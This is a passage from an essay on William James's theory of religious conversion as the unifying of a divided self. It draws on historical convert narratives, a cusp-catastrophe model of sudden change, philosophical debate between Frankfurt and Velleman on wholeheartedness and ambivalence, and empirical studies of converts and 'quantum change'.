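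Starbuck divided conversions into two types. In the volitional type, a person builds up new moral and religious habits, usually gradually but with spurts. Starbuck compares these spurts to an athlete suddenly grasping the finer points of a game he has long practised. In the self-surrender type, relief comes only after the person stops trying to bring it about. James thought the difference was not radical, since even the most deliberate reformer has moments of letting go, and in most cases the last step happens without the help of the will.

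James compares this change to recalling a forgotten name. Working through the places and people connected with the name usually helps, but sometimes it seems jammed, and the harder one tries, the less likely it is to come. If one gives up and thinks about something else, the name may turn up half an hour later. James supposes that the effort started a hidden process, which carried on after the effort stopped. On this view, effort helps at first but gets in the way past a certain point.

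Starbuck explains why this should happen in conversion. A person seeking conversion knows in detail what is wrong with him but has only a dim idea of the life he wants, so most of his effort goes into struggling away from sin. Meanwhile, the change developing in him has a fairly definite direction of its own, and he may interfere with it by pushing towards his inaccurate picture of the goal. Starbuck adds that a person who exerts his will is still acting from the imperfect self he hopes to leave.

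The American missionary David Brainerd is James's best case, and shows this second point more clearly than Starbuck's wording does. One Friday morning in July 1739, while walking in a solitary place, Brainerd saw that all his schemes for winning salvation were useless. He had believed that he fasted and prayed for the glory of God, but he now decided that he had only ever wanted his own happiness, and that his prayers had no more merit than paddling in the water with his hand. Any further effort to save himself would therefore have exercised the old centre, the self-interest he was trying to escape.

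He remained in this state until Sunday evening, when he went back to the same place and tried to pray but had no heart for it. His former concern and religious feelings had gone, and he thought that the Spirit of God had left him, yet he was disconsolate but "not distressed". After praying dully for about half an hour, he was walking through a thick grove when "unspeakable glory" seemed to open to him. For a while he was so absorbed in God that he did not think about his own salvation.

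The dullness is central to James's explanation. He thinks there are only two ways to get rid of a feeling such as worry or despair. An opposite feeling may overpower it, or the person may become so exhausted by the struggle that he stops caring. Telling him that all is well doesn't help, because everything he is aware of seems to contradict it, and he can't will himself to believe what looks plainly false. But if the worry lapses even briefly, the new feeling can replace it and last. The revivalist Charles Finney reported a similar lull. He noticed that he was no longer anxious about his soul, took this for a bad sign, and tried and failed to make himself anxious again.

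James says that conversion does not require exhaustion. His first convert in Lecture IX, Stephen Bradley, was unmoved by a terrifying sermon on the last judgment and went home to bed indifferent to religion. Within about five minutes his heart was racing and he was overcome with happiness. Such reports also do not show that surrender causes the change. Anyone who struggles until he is converted will stop struggling at about the time of his conversion, whether the surrender or the conversion comes first. Starbuck thought that surrender and new determination were "really the same thing", the first seen from the side of the old self and the second from the side of the new. If so, it makes little sense to ask which produced the other. James's sources are also mostly people for whom surrender worked, since those who gave up, waited and felt nothing had less reason to publish their memoirs.

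### The tipping solid

The other way out of despair is overpowering feeling. In the saintliness lectures, James imagines a soldier who wants to run out of fear but also wants to advance because he dreads cowardice. He wavers until one emotion becomes strong enough to override the others. He may catch fury from his comrades' charge or panic from their retreat. James also repeats a story about a flood in India, in which a tiger swam to a hill where people had taken refuge and lay there panting, so terrified that a man could walk up and shoot it. Fear, he writes, had "formed a new centre for his character".

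Had the tiger survived, it would presumably have gone back to eating people when the water went down, so any change in it was very temporary. An intense emotion may explain how an aim gains control, but something else has to explain how the aim keeps it after the emotion fades. James explains this by comparing the process to tipping over a polyhedron, a solid with many flat faces. A lever, which stands for the emotional influence, pries it up against the initial pull of gravity, which stands for the old habits and inhibitions. If the lever stops too soon, the solid falls back, which James calls a relapse. If its centre of gravity passes beyond the edge, it topples onto another face and stays there without further help.

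James gave no equation for this. The following is a modern reconstruction, using the cusp, the simplest equation in catastrophe theory (a branch of mathematics that deals with sudden changes under gradual influences) that produces jumps. Let *x* stand for the position of a person's centre, negative in the old life and positive in the new, and let *b* be the strength of the push towards the new life. Then define

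V(x) = x⁴/4 − 3x²/2 − bx.

V is the height of a landscape, and *x* is the position of a ball that rolls downhill at a speed equal to the slope. The ball can rest only where the slope is zero, which means where x³ − 3x = b. With no push, there are three such places. Two are valleys, at x = −1.73 and x = 1.73, and the third is the top of the hill between them, at x = 0. Suppose the ball starts in the old valley and the push changes slowly:

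| Push *b* | What happens to the ball |
|---|---|
| 0 | It rests at −1.73, the old state |
| Rises to 1 | It shifts to −1.53 |
| Rises to 1.9 | It shifts to −1.18 |
| Falls back to 0 | It returns to −1.73, a relapse |
| Rises to 2 | The old valley vanishes and the ball moves to 2 |
| Falls back to 0 | It rests at 1.73, the new state |
| Falls to −1.9 | It shifts to 1.18, still on the new side |
| Falls to −2 | The new valley vanishes and the ball moves to −2 |

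At the critical point, *b* = 2, the condition for rest becomes (x + 1)²(x − 2) = 0. The old valley and the hilltop have merged into a level spot at x = −1, and the slightest disturbance there sends the ball down to x = 2. A push of 1.9 has no lasting effect, but a push of 2 moves the person to a new resting place, where they stay unless something pushes about as hard the other way. This persistence of a change after its cause has ended is called hysteresis.

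James called the revolution "irreversible", but the equation supports only the weaker claim that it strongly resists reversal. The same is true of his own image, because a second lever could pry the solid back onto its first face. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. When the push fades from 2 to 0, the ball slips back from position 2 to position 1.73 but stays in the new valley, much as Starbuck's church members lost some of their warmth without changing their faith.

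The model also explains the undermined building. At b = 0, the ball has to climb 2.25 units to leave the old valley. At b = 1.9, it has to climb only about 0.024, roughly one per cent as much. Yet the ball has moved only a third of the way from −1.73 to the middle. Someone in this state would still look like his old self, but a small shock that would once have done nothing could now convert him.

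The model needs a second variable to represent exhaustion. The 3 in the formula sets how deep the valleys are, and replacing it with a variable *c* makes the critical push 2(c/3)^1.5. Suppose that *c* measures how much the person has invested in the struggle. When *c* is 3, a push of 0.1 is too weak to move the ball out of its valley. But if exhaustion lowers *c* while the push stays at 0.1, the old valley disappears when *c* reaches about 0.41, and the ball crosses to the positive side. When *c* recovers to 3, the ball settles at about 1.75. A push one-twentieth as strong as the usual critical value is enough because it acts while the person has stopped caring. Trying harder might make the crossing more difficult. If the extra effort raised *c* from 3 to 4, the critical push would rise from 2 to about 3.1. This fits Brainerd's weekend rather well, but no one has measured *c* in a convert,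 and a model with two adjustable variables can be made to fit many different conversion accounts.

### Evidence for a critical point

The earliest data on this are Starbuck's figures for conviction of sin, the distress felt by converts. It was more intense than ordinary adolescent turmoil but lasted only a fifth as long. He thought revival preaching intensifies a normal process and brings it to a definite crisis. A threshold would shorten the distress in this way, because a push that grows five times as fast reaches the critical point in a fifth of the time.

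But a difference in how people date the end of their distress would also produce Starbuck's figure. A convert can date it to the evening when he came forward at a meeting, whereas ordinary adolescent gloom ends without a ceremony, and someone looking back may place its end almost anywhere. Starbuck was also comparing different people, and those who went to revivals may already have differed from the rest. His figure is consistent with a critical point but is weak evidence for one.

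Modern researchers have tested the cusp model on attitudes, an approach the psychologist Han van der Maas explains in his textbook *Complex systems research in Psychology* (2024). Here *b* is the information for or against a position, and *c* is how involved the person is with the issue. People who care little should shift smoothly as the information changes and drift back to neutral when the information stops, while people who care a great deal should resist for a long time and then jump. A business card behaves the same way. If one pushes its middle sideways without squeezing its ends, it springs back when the pushing stops. If one squeezes the ends, it bows to one side, and a hard enough push snaps it to the other, where it stays.

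van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt (2003), in *Sudden Transitions in Attitudes*, analysed large sets of data on political attitudes and found support for the model. They also reanalysed answers that Stouffer and colleagues had published in 1949 about demobilisation. Among respondents who did not feel strongly, opinions clustered around a single peak. Among those who did, they split into two camps with few people between, as the cusp requires when *c* is high. However, people who feel strongly about something are likely to choose an extreme answer in any case, and van der Maas and colleagues themselves warn that involvement may not be independent of the attitude.

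Later results are less favourable. *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor?* (2025) used five representative surveys from 79 countries to test a related network model of opinion. More involved people held more extreme attitudes, as the model predicts. Its predictions held for attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, but for general political orientation and attitudes to the European Union, involvement either had no effect or was associated with patterns that contradicted the model. Perhaps the cusp model suits sharply defined questions that force people to take a side. Conversion might be such a question at a Methodist revival, but less so in a family that goes to church only at Christmas.

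A survey taken at one time can't show that anyone jumped from one camp of opinion to another, because two camps may exist without any jumps. A record of someone changing quickly doesn't prove a jump either, because a smooth process can also speed up. *Complex systems research in Psychology* distinguishes the two by what happens if the influence stops changing halfway. In a smooth process the person stays halfway, while in a true jump the halfway position is unstable and the person keeps moving to one side or the other. Experimenters can run such tests on perception. In one experiment, pairs of lights flash at opposite corners of a rectangle, and viewers see them move either up and down or from side to side. As the rectangle slowly changes shape, viewers keep seeing the original motion past the point where they would switch if the shape were changing in the opposite direction. This is called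 hysteresis, and the experimenters ruled out slow responses as the explanation. Nobody can adjust a person's religious influences so finely, and according to the textbook, sudden shifts are very hard to catch even in repeated measurements of ordinary attitudes.

If anyone tested the cusp model on converts, the most useful people to study would be those who stay half-religious for years under a steady influence. When *c* is high, the model has no stable state between the two extremes, so a large number of stable, lukewarm believers who cared deeply about religion would be strong evidence against it.

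Even a good fit would not fill the gap James admitted. Researchers who use the cusp in this way assume a landscape with two valleys and check whether behaviour matches it, rather than deriving the valleys from what is known about how aims work. So the model would not explain why *b* passed 2 on that particular Sunday, which is the question James left open about heat. In *Cascading transitions in psych-social systems*, van der Maas lists the lack of explanatory mathematical models as one of two reasons why researchers can't yet predict or control tipping points such as radicalisation or giving up smoking.

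### A switch is not yet a unity

The polyhedron illustrates how something moves from one stable position to another, but not how a divided self becomes whole, which was its purpose. When b = 0 in the equation, the old valley is exactly as deep as the new one, so the ball at 1.73 represents a self no more unified than the ball at −1.73. The same equation could describe someone who was never divided, such as a contented clerk who became an equally contented monk.

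The model can also represent alternation. If random disturbances keep jolting the ball and the valleys are shallow, it hops back and forth between them, as Alline went back and forth between his parties and his prayers. At b = 0 the height of the hill between the valleys is c²/4, so raising *c* from 1 to 3 raises the hill from 0.25 to 2.25, and with moderate jolts the hopping nearly stops. The person has then settled, though he could have done so on either side, and he has settled because he cares more, without having reconciled his aims.

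The model can't represent coexistence, in which someone acts from one aim while still longing for another, because it describes the person's position with a single number. Two converts might both rest at 1.73, even though one is free of the old desire and the other fights it every evening. Telling them apart requires knowing what happened to the defeated aims.

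## What kind of unity conversion produces

A conflict between two aims can end in at least three ways. In elimination, one aim disappears. In subordination, it survives but gives way whenever it clashes with the other. In integration, the person finds a wider aim that serves both. For example, a man who drinks mainly because he is lonely may also want to keep his job. After elimination, whiskey no longer tempts him. After subordination, he would still like a drink but goes home instead. After integration, he spends his evenings with people who don't drink and finds with them the company he used to look for in bars. His employer would see much the same improvement in each case.

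James's text supports all three. In Lecture IX, an aim expels its rivals, which is elimination. In Lecture VIII, his description of functions "in right subordination" suggests subordination. But that lecture ends with Tolstoy and Bunyan, whose sadness survived as "a minor ingredient in the heart of the faith" that overcame it, and this sounds more like integration.

### The end of an appetite

S. H. Hadley is James's clearest case of elimination. One evening Hadley sat in a Harlem saloon, homeless and friendless. He had pawned or sold everything he could to buy drink, and had suffered from delirium tremens for four nights. He pounded the bar, swore never to drink again, and had himself locked up at a police station. After his release he went to Jerry M'Auley's mission, where he heard twenty-five or thirty people testify that God had saved them from rum, and he knelt among a crowd of drunkards.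 He wrote of the time since that moment, "I have never wanted a drink of whiskey," and said he had never seen enough money to make him take one.

Hadley claims here both that no money would make him drink whiskey and that he never wanted it after his conversion. Only the second claim describes elimination, since a man who craved whiskey every night could truthfully make the first. We have only Hadley's word for the second. He had promised God a lifetime of work in exchange for losing the appetite, and he went on to rescue drunkards in New York, where a story of complete release must have been useful. He may still have been telling the truth, and James found several similar reports.

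In some of these reports, losing an appetite and gaining a new centre seem to be separate events. The Oxford graduate who converted over a book in his bedroom got drunk in a hayfield the next day. His desire for drink left him only after a second surrender, so he had his new centre before he lost the old appetite. A woman named Louisa, whom James quotes in *Saintliness*, prayed at about forty to be able to stop smoking, but could not stop. At fifty-three she heard an inner voice tell her to lay down smoking. She put her pipe on the mantelpiece and never wanted it again. Nothing in her account suggests that religion became more central to her that day. Another man lost his taste for tobacco and liquor on his way home from a Holiness meeting, then spent ten or eleven years "in the wilderness with its ups and downs". His appetite for liquor never came back, though his religious life was evidently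 going badly.

James thought these sudden losses resembled hypnotists' cures of bad habits. Starbuck proposed that the brain centres connected with spiritual life become cut off from the lower ones. If so, the old impulse may still exist but be unable to affect the person. Starbuck's own examples differ. One convert said that temptations still came from outside but that "there is nothing within to respond to them". Another felt a wall of brass around him that kept off Satan's darts. The first man seems to have lost the desire, but the second apparently still needed protection from it.

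### Rivals that remain

Tolstoy took two years to decide that his despair came from the artificial, ambitious life of his own class and not from life in general. He gave up that life to live like the peasants, and felt right and happy, or relatively so. He recognized his returning energy as his youthful belief that the sole purpose of his life was to be better. His disgust with the world also stayed, and his later works attack the church, the professions, the empire and fashionable society. But the disgust that had once made him suicidal now supported his reasons for living differently. In this respect his new life is a fair example of integration, although he dealt with his worldly ambition by renouncing it.

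Bunyan's case is different, though James pairs the two men. His peace came and went "twenty times a day" for years before it settled. Even afterwards, he wrote that parting from his wife and children, especially his blind child, whom he loved most, was like pulling the flesh from his bones. He resolved to "venture you all with God" anyway. His love for his family was as strong as ever, but he subordinated it to his faith and acted against it.

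Henry Alline, by contrast, permanently lost his taste for the parties that had tormented him, and even for innocent pleasures. Years later he recorded in his diary that he had preached at a wedding and had the happiness of preventing "carnal mirth". He was happy in his strenuous way, but James says that life remained for him "a sad and patient trial", so eliminating a rival desire evidently doesn't guarantee cheerfulness.

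### Contending desires and one direction

Leuba, whom James quotes in Lecture X, described the convert's state of confidence as the mental side of a growth "reducing contending desires to one direction". The phrase fits all three outcomes, because a person's desires can lead in one direction whether the opposing desire has disappeared, been outweighed or come to support the same aim.

A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose, in keeping with James's picture of impulses and inhibitions, that the new aim pushes with a strength of 5 and the old aim with a strength of 3, and that in a bad month the new aim weakens to 2. The numbers are arbitrary, and the last row assumes that all the old aim's strength now supports the new one:

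| Outcome | Net push in an ordinary month | Net push in a bad month |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 5 | 2 |
| Subordination | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Integration | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

All three converts move towards the new life in an ordinary month, but in the bad month only the one with a subordinated desire goes back to the old life.

Most of Starbuck's hundred church members admitted to backsliding, though only six had changed their faith. James, following Starbuck, thought most of the lapses were a loss of ardour, not of the centre. He writes in *Saintliness* that "meaner motives might temporarily prevail" when excitement ebbs, though the higher insight generally remains paramount. If meaner motives can prevail, they still exist, so these converts had at most subordinated their old aims.

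James's reading also fits poorly with his own definition. If the centre is wherever the heat is, a centre that has lost its ardour should be less of a centre. The word "habitual" could answer this objection, because an aim could be hot most of the time and still cool now and then. But whether that answer works depends on how long the lapses lasted, which the figures James gives don't include.

In Starbuck's words, converts "tend to feel themselves identified with" the religious life. But a man can feel identified with a religion while acting on different aims all week. *Backsliding and Bad Faith* distinguishes people who backslide while still aspiring to do better from people who are in denial, and notes that both may say the same words. The church members described themselves, so the survey could not separate the two groups. Better evidence would be whether they recovered without help. Someone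 who has kept his centre should return to his religious aims when the bad month ends, while someone who has lost it would need something like a second conversion.

### Frankfurt and the outlawed desire

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered an account on which a person can be unified even though the rival desire survives. He called this condition wholeheartedness, and set it out in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), building on his earlier work. The argument runs roughly as follows:

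1. People have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want this craving not to govern what he does.
2. These higher desires can conflict too. As Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, points out, settling the conflict by appeal to a third level of desire invites a fourth, and so on without end.
3. A decisive commitment stops the regress. Frankfurt compares it to checking a sum, where at some point a person settles on an answer and sees no need to check again.
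4. By committing himself, the person identifies with one desire and rejects the other. He doesn't just rank the rejected desire lower; he treats it as an "outlaw", external to himself.
5. The conflict between two of his desires thereby becomes a conflict between him and a desire. He is now undivided, even if the outlaw goes on troubling him.

In an earlier paper, which Levine discusses in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, Frankfurt held that a severe enough conflict among a person's higher desires "destroys him as a person" and leaves him a helpless bystander to whatever moves him.

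In terms of the three outcomes, wholeheartedness is subordination in which the person also stops regarding the subordinated desire as his own. Two converts might feel the same craving and resist it equally well. One says that part of him still wants to drink, while the other says that the craving comes but has nothing to do with what he wants. Frankfurt would call only the second man wholehearted. Augustine fell somewhere between them, since he felt only "more myself" in the better of his two wills. This suggests that identification comes in degrees, unlike the status of an outlaw.

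Scanlon, rereading twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles, noticed that Frankfurt first used wholeheartedness to ask which desires are a person's own, as a condition for judging him morally, and later to describe an ideal of psychic health. Frankfurt compared making up one's mind to the way a body heals itself. A critic can therefore accept that people disown desires and still deny that doing so is good for them.

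### The Rat Man's cure

J. David Velleman makes this criticism in "Identification and Identity", reprinted in *Self to Self* (2020). His example is Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and violently hated his father. The patient would do something and then undo it, or think something and then contradict it. Freud described a splitting of the personality, so the case seems at first to support wholeheartedness.

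Velleman argues that the patient was ill because of how he had dealt with his ambivalence. He often thought of harm coming to his father, but insisted that these were mere "trains of thought", not wishes, and told Freud that they were foreign and repugnant to him. He directed his hostility at Freud, himself and others instead. Since he never let his hatred mix with his love, neither feeling could moderate the other. He had disowned an unwelcome desire, much as Frankfurt recommends, and the result was neurosis. Velleman thinks the patient should have accepted that he was ambivalent about his father, and suspects that wholeheartedness appeals to us because we are afraid of our mixed feelings and want a safe way to deal with them.

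Velleman anticipates Frankfurt's reply that the Rat Man concealed the meaning of his hatred from himself, whereas a wholehearted person knows exactly what he feels and consciously refuses to side with it. Velleman answers that this would hardly have been healthier, but he relies on common sense about mixed emotions and on Freud's interpretation of one patient. The case shows that disowning a desire can go badly when a person also misunderstands it, but leaves open what happens when he understands it.

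The reply seems stronger for some desires than for others. If Hadley had still craved whiskey, he would have lost little by treating the craving as foreign, because he probably had nothing to learn from it. But anger at a father may rest on a real grievance, and a son who treats the anger as foreign avoids finding out whether it does. Forgiveness raises a similar difficulty. Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, uses Velleman's example to argue that one important kind of forgiveness involves an ambivalence that is hard to reconcile with wholeheartedness. That would matter for converts, who often report that they can suddenly forgive their enemies.

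*In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (Gunnarsson, 2014) draws finer distinctions among the possible responses to ambivalence. Gunnarsson uses the film *Donnie Brasco*, in which an FBI agent infiltrates the Mafia and comes to value the criminal life, and imagines that the agent cannot decide which life is better. The agent could reject one life completely, or look for a compromise that keeps some of what attracted him to each. He could choose one and still feel the loss of the other, which Gunnarsson calls residual ambivalence. He could also stop comparing the two lives and pursue each separately, or live both while still trying, and failing, to decide between them.

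As Gunnarsson observes, most philosophers who defend ambivalence against Frankfurt, including Velleman, defend only the residual kind. Both sides can therefore agree that Bunyan should make up his mind about leaving his family, but disagree about whether a healthy man in his position would still feel pain at parting from them. Velleman has the better case, since a Bunyan who felt no pain would have been more unified but not obviously healthier.

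The agent who keeps his two lives apart is a harder case for Frankfurt. He is fully committed to each life, and so wholehearted in each, yet he is as divided as James's President would be if he spent half of every year in the woods. Being wholehearted about whatever one is doing is therefore not enough for unity. Gunnarsson admires the agent who lives both lives and keeps deliberating, for example as a policeman in Berlin on weekdays and a criminal in New York at weekends. He argues that this is sometimes the only way to be true to oneself, but leaves open whether it is rational, moral or good for anyone.

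### Ultimate concerns

Robert Emmons, who helped devise the striving grid, approached unity by asking what stands at the top of a person's goals. In *The Psychology of Ultimate Concerns* (1999) he borrowed the phrase "ultimate concern" from the theologian Paul Tillich, who used it for whatever a person takes with unconditional seriousness. Goals form a hierarchy. Someone visits a sick neighbour to be kind, and tries to be kind to please God. If enough of her lesser goals serve the same highest goal, it can organise the rest by giving them a common purpose and a reason to put some before others.

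This is a more precise version of James's centre, and it explains how a conversion could unify someone without removing any of her everyday aims. She might go on working, raising children and seeing her friends, but now do all of this for the sake of God.

A single highest goal is nevertheless compatible with fierce conflict lower down. Suppose Bunyan had filled in the grid with three strivings: to serve God, to preach, and to provide for his family. He might plausibly have regarded both preaching and caring for a blind child as ways of serving God. But he spent twelve years in prison for his nonconformity, and a man in prison is not much of a provider. On the scale from −2 to +2, his invented answers might be:

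| Success in | Effect on serving God | Effect on preaching | Effect on providing for family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving God | | +2 | 0 |
| Preaching | +2 | | −2 |
| Providing for family | +2 | −2 | |

Preaching and providing harm each other as much as the scale allows, even though the six answers add up to +2, an average of about +0.33, which suggests mild harmony. The highest goal raises the total because both of the others serve it, but he can't use it to decide which of them to give up. It may even make the conflict worse. If he wanted to preach only because he enjoyed it, he could give it up for his family's sake without much guilt. Once both are duties to God, he can't dismiss either as illegitimate.

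In Frankfurt's harsher example, Agamemnon must sacrifice either his daughter or the army he commands, and he loves both. Frankfurt says that the choice destroys his unity so completely that the person he was no longer exists. Velleman replies that Agamemnon's wife later murders him for the choice, and the legend would lose much of its power if the man she killed were not the man who made it. Bunyan also remained the same person. He had one highest goal and acted on it, but the underlying conflict still hurt him.

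### Room for one kind of affection

A person can avoid conflicts between loves by having fewer of them, but James knew this could be harmful. In *The Value of Saintliness* he describes people in whom the love of God "expels all human loves and human uses". When such a person is aggressive, the usual danger is fanaticism, which James defines as loyalty carried to a convulsive extreme. The fanatic resents every slight to his God, and may unify his world by forcibly removing whatever conflicts with it. James's example is Catherine of Siena, who wanted Christians to stop fighting one another and thought the best way to unite them was a crusade against the Turks.

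Gentler people narrow their own lives. Margaret Mary Alacoque, a French nun who had visions of the heart of Christ, became so absorbed in his love that her convent could find no use for her. Her superiors tried her in the infirmary, the kitchen, where she dropped everything, and then the school. Louis of Gonzaga vowed perpetual chastity at ten and joined the Jesuits at seventeen. When someone asked how many brothers and sisters he had, he had to count them before he could answer. After three months of eating in the refectory, he had to ask where the rector sat, because he had always kept his eyes down.

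James blames the extravagance of saints mainly on narrow intellects, not on too much love of God. He thinks that hardly any faculty can be too strong if the others are strong enough to balance it. On this view, integration is the best kind of unity because it preserves the most. Elimination may be harmless, as when Hadley gave up whiskey, or disastrous, as when Louis lost nearly all interest in his family.

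James admits that no judge of religion is impartial, and his own judgments here are those of a modern Protestant who values public usefulness. He finds "absolutely no human use" in Saint Teresa, though he praises her intellect and talent for business on the same page. A Carmelite would see her life differently. But his main point holds despite this bias, since even an admirer of Louis would have to grant that Louis's peace of mind depended on seeing very little.

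### Telling the outcomes apart

Louis also illustrates how hard it is to tell elimination from subordination. His biographer says that he never felt the slightest temptation against chastity. Yet he would listen to his mother's maids only through a barely open door, and he avoided being alone even with his mother. These precautions would have been unnecessary unless he had a desire to resist. A convert who meets the old temptation without defences gives better evidence. The man who lost his taste for liquor after the Holiness meeting walked home past saloons, smelled the fumes and felt nothing. If he had been suppressing a craving, he should have felt at least some pull, and perhaps crossed the street.

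Such a test is still only as reliable as the convert's report of what he felt. The Rat Man would have said he had no wish to harm his father. An observer who suspected repression would have to look for signs of the missing desire elsewhere, such as in unexplained anger at someone else or in actions the person keeps doing and undoing.

The observer should also watch what happens when the new aim weakens, because a desire that was only subordinated ought to regain control then. The man from the Holiness meeting, however, went through a decade of religious ups and downs without wanting a drink. Sobriety alone would not show that the desire was gone, since a drinker may stay sober through a religious crisis because he fears losing his job.

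Integration requires a different test, because the old aim should still show in what the person does. The lonely drinker still seeks company every evening, but now he finds it among sober friends. If those friends moved away, he would feel the old loneliness and might well go back to the bar. A man who had lost his taste for whiskey would miss his friends too, but their leaving would give him no new reason to drink.

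## Studies that ask converts to look back, and rival explanations

All of these tests require following converts over time. Most researchers have instead met converts once, after the change, and asked them what they are like now and were like before.

### Converts and other students

Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998), in *Spiritual Conversion*, used this method to test James's definition directly. They predicted that converts would remember a divided self and describe their present self as unified. They screened 695 psychology students at a Midwestern university and ended up with 130 Christians with an average age of 19. Forty had experienced a conversion to God, Jesus or another higher power in the past two years without changing denomination. Another forty had grown more religious in that time but reported no conversion. The remaining fifty were religious and had not changed.

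Each student filled in one questionnaire about two periods. Those whose religion had changed described themselves six months before the change and again in the present. The others described themselves six months before the study and in the present. One scale, called self-identity, measured how coherent and integrated they felt. A higher score means less integrated:

| Group | Before (recalled) | Now | Change |
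|---|---|---|---|
| Converts | 9.65 | 6.52 | −3.13 |
| More religious, no conversion | 9.25 | 6.12 | −3.13 |
| No religious change | 7.92 | 7.44 | −0.48 |

The converts' scores are what James would have predicted, and Zinnbauer and Pargament quote his definition to describe them. But the definition fits the students in the second row equally well, since their score fell by exactly the same amount. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how much their self-esteem, self-confidence or closeness to God had changed. Reported integration rose with both kinds of religious change, not only with conversion.

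The same pattern appeared in the students' memories of stress. Converts and students who had become more religious scored significantly higher than unchanged students for how stressful their lives had felt (32.02 and 31.30, compared with 26.84), but did not differ significantly from each other. When the students went through a list of stressful events, however, the three groups did not differ reliably, so it is not clear that those who changed had harder lives.

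Zinnbauer and Pargament also expected converts to have wanted a radical change. They asked the students which of four short descriptions best fitted their earlier state, from a strong need for "a big change, a radical change" to contentment with life as it was. The groups did not differ. This is weak evidence against James. People who felt wrong and unhappy should have wanted to become different, but Zinnbauer and Pargament wrote the descriptions for this study and had no evidence that the measure was reliable.

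Converts differed from the more religious students on only one main measure, how far they thought the experience had transformed their lives. On a scale from 8 to 56, converts averaged 48.23 and the more religious students 45.02. However, the converts' descriptions of themselves had changed no more than the other students' had.

The study may have been too small to find other differences. With forty students in each group, a difference had to be about 0.6 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. But the groups showed no sign of differing on self-identity, so there was no hint of a difference that a larger sample might confirm.

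The interviews also suggest that the two groups may have differed mostly in what they called their experience. One convert accepted Christ after a friend repeatedly explained things to her. She doubted that she had started a new life, because she thought she already had many Christian characteristics. A young man in the group without conversions said his change "really just happened suddenly" when a friend on his school's track team died. He had gone to a Catholic school, and Catholics have less reason than evangelicals to call such an experience a conversion.

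James could therefore reply that many students in both groups had converted in his sense, since his definition covers gradual change. The remaining contrast, with the students who hadn't changed, depends heavily on memory. The two groups that changed improved by 2.65 points more than the third, but 1.53 of those points come from their worse opinion of their past selves and only 1.12 from their better opinion of their present ones. Nobody measured those past selves at the time, and people who believe that God has rescued them have a reason to remember needing rescue. Sociologists whom Zinnbauer and Pargament discuss, including James Beckford, argued in the 1970s that converts reconstruct their pasts as worse than they were. Beckford thought that converts rehearse these accounts, knowingly or not, until the accounts fit what their group teaches. The students' answers therefore can't show whether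 their old lives were broken or whether they had learned to describe them that way.

Zinnbauer and Pargament defend recalled scores with an example from management training. A new executive rates herself an average leader. She then takes a course, learns what good leadership involves, and realises that she used to be below average. By her new standard she is average now. Her ratings before and after the course are the same, so comparing them would suggest that she had learned nothing. The improvement appears only when her current rating is compared with her revised rating of her earlier self. In several studies, revised ratings agreed better with objective measures than the original ratings did.

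This argument works well for leadership but poorly for divided selves, because researchers can test a manager's knowledge or ask her colleagues about her, but they have no comparable check on whether someone was inwardly divided two years ago. James also held that the convert felt wrong and unhappy while divided. A student who realizes only afterwards that she was divided may be right, but she did not fit his definition.

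### Sudden transformations

The psychologist William Miller wondered whether anyone really changes overnight, like Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. He used the term "quantum change" for a sudden, vivid and lasting transformation, which need not be religious. In *Quantum Change*, Miller and C'de Baca describe asking readers of a local newspaper for stories of unexpected personal transformation. They interviewed 55 people, on average eleven years after the event. Miller explains in *Featured Research* that they meant only to describe what had happened before, during and after it.

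The participants rated how important 50 values were to them before and after the change. According to Spirituality & Health's *Anatomy of a Quantum Change* (2012), spirituality rose from the bottom third of the list to first place for men and third for women. According to the Red Deer Advocate's *Life enjoys taking us by surprise*, men had previously ranked wealth first, followed by adventure, achievement, pleasure and respect. Achievement, adventure, fame, power and being respected then fell a long way. Women came to care less about fitting in, safety and self-control. Family became more important to men and less important to women.

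Some of this reordering is automatic, because a value that climbs from 34th place or lower to first pushes at least 33 others down by one. Small drops therefore mean little. But some values fell a long way in the men's rankings, and these were concentrated among values to do with status and excitement. This is good evidence that the participants believed their lives had a new centre. It doesn't show that they had become more unified, because we can't tell from a ranking whether the values conflict. A man who now puts God first and his family second may be more torn than he was when he put money first and adventure second.

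The interviews do not consistently show a division beforehand either. Miller told Peat (2022), in *Leaving 'bah humbug' behind*, that half of the participants had been in one of the worst situations of their lives. They may have been desperate without being divided, like Foster's ruined spendthrift. Others had no apparent crisis. The *Spirituality & Health* article suggests that in such people an underlying discrepancy may have suddenly resolved. That may be so, but if we assume a hidden division whenever we can't find a visible one, no case could count against James.

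Miller and C'de Baca (2001) report in *The Landscape of Quantum Change* that more than four in five participants said the experience had taken them completely by surprise. They add that many would have scoffed the day before at the idea that they needed a new personality. The figure is less impressive because the newspaper request had asked for unexpected transformations.

In one of their cases the conflict came after the change. A woman who had been living with her boyfriend suddenly felt extremely guilty about it, and ashamed of much else in her past. "I didn't have that guilt before," she told them. She had since married him, but was still sad about the time she had wasted and the people she had misled. Her experience gave her new aims, which brought her into conflict with her own past. A new centre can also leave conduct much as it was. John Newton, the slave-ship captain who wrote "Amazing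 Grace", made several more slaving voyages after his transformation before he finally changed his ways.

Miller followed up the same people ten years later and told Peat that the change "had not reversed". This supports James's claim of stability, and it is better evidence than a single interview because the researchers met the same people twice. But when the study began, the participants' changes had already lasted eleven years on average. Someone whose transformation had worn off after eighteen months would have had little reason to answer the advertisement, so the sample probably makes such changes look more stable than they are.

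### Spiritual goals and conflict

Neither of these studies measured conflict between people's aims, which is what James's theory is about. In *Assessing Spirituality Through Personal Goals*, Emmons, Cheung and Tehrani (1998) measured this conflict with the striving grid, using fifteen strivings for each person. They also calculated the share of each person's strivings that were spiritual, counting both religious goals, such as living at all times for God, and nonreligious ones, such as immersing oneself in nature. This share roughly measures how central spiritual aims are to a person, and in Emmons's samples it has ranged from zero to nearly half.

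In *Gods and Goals*, Emmons (2008) cites the grid ratings as "some support" for the view that religious striving integrates a personality. People with more spiritual strivings were also more satisfied with their lives and marriages, and these links were stronger among women. These people rated their spiritual strivings as more important than their other strivings and as taking more effort.

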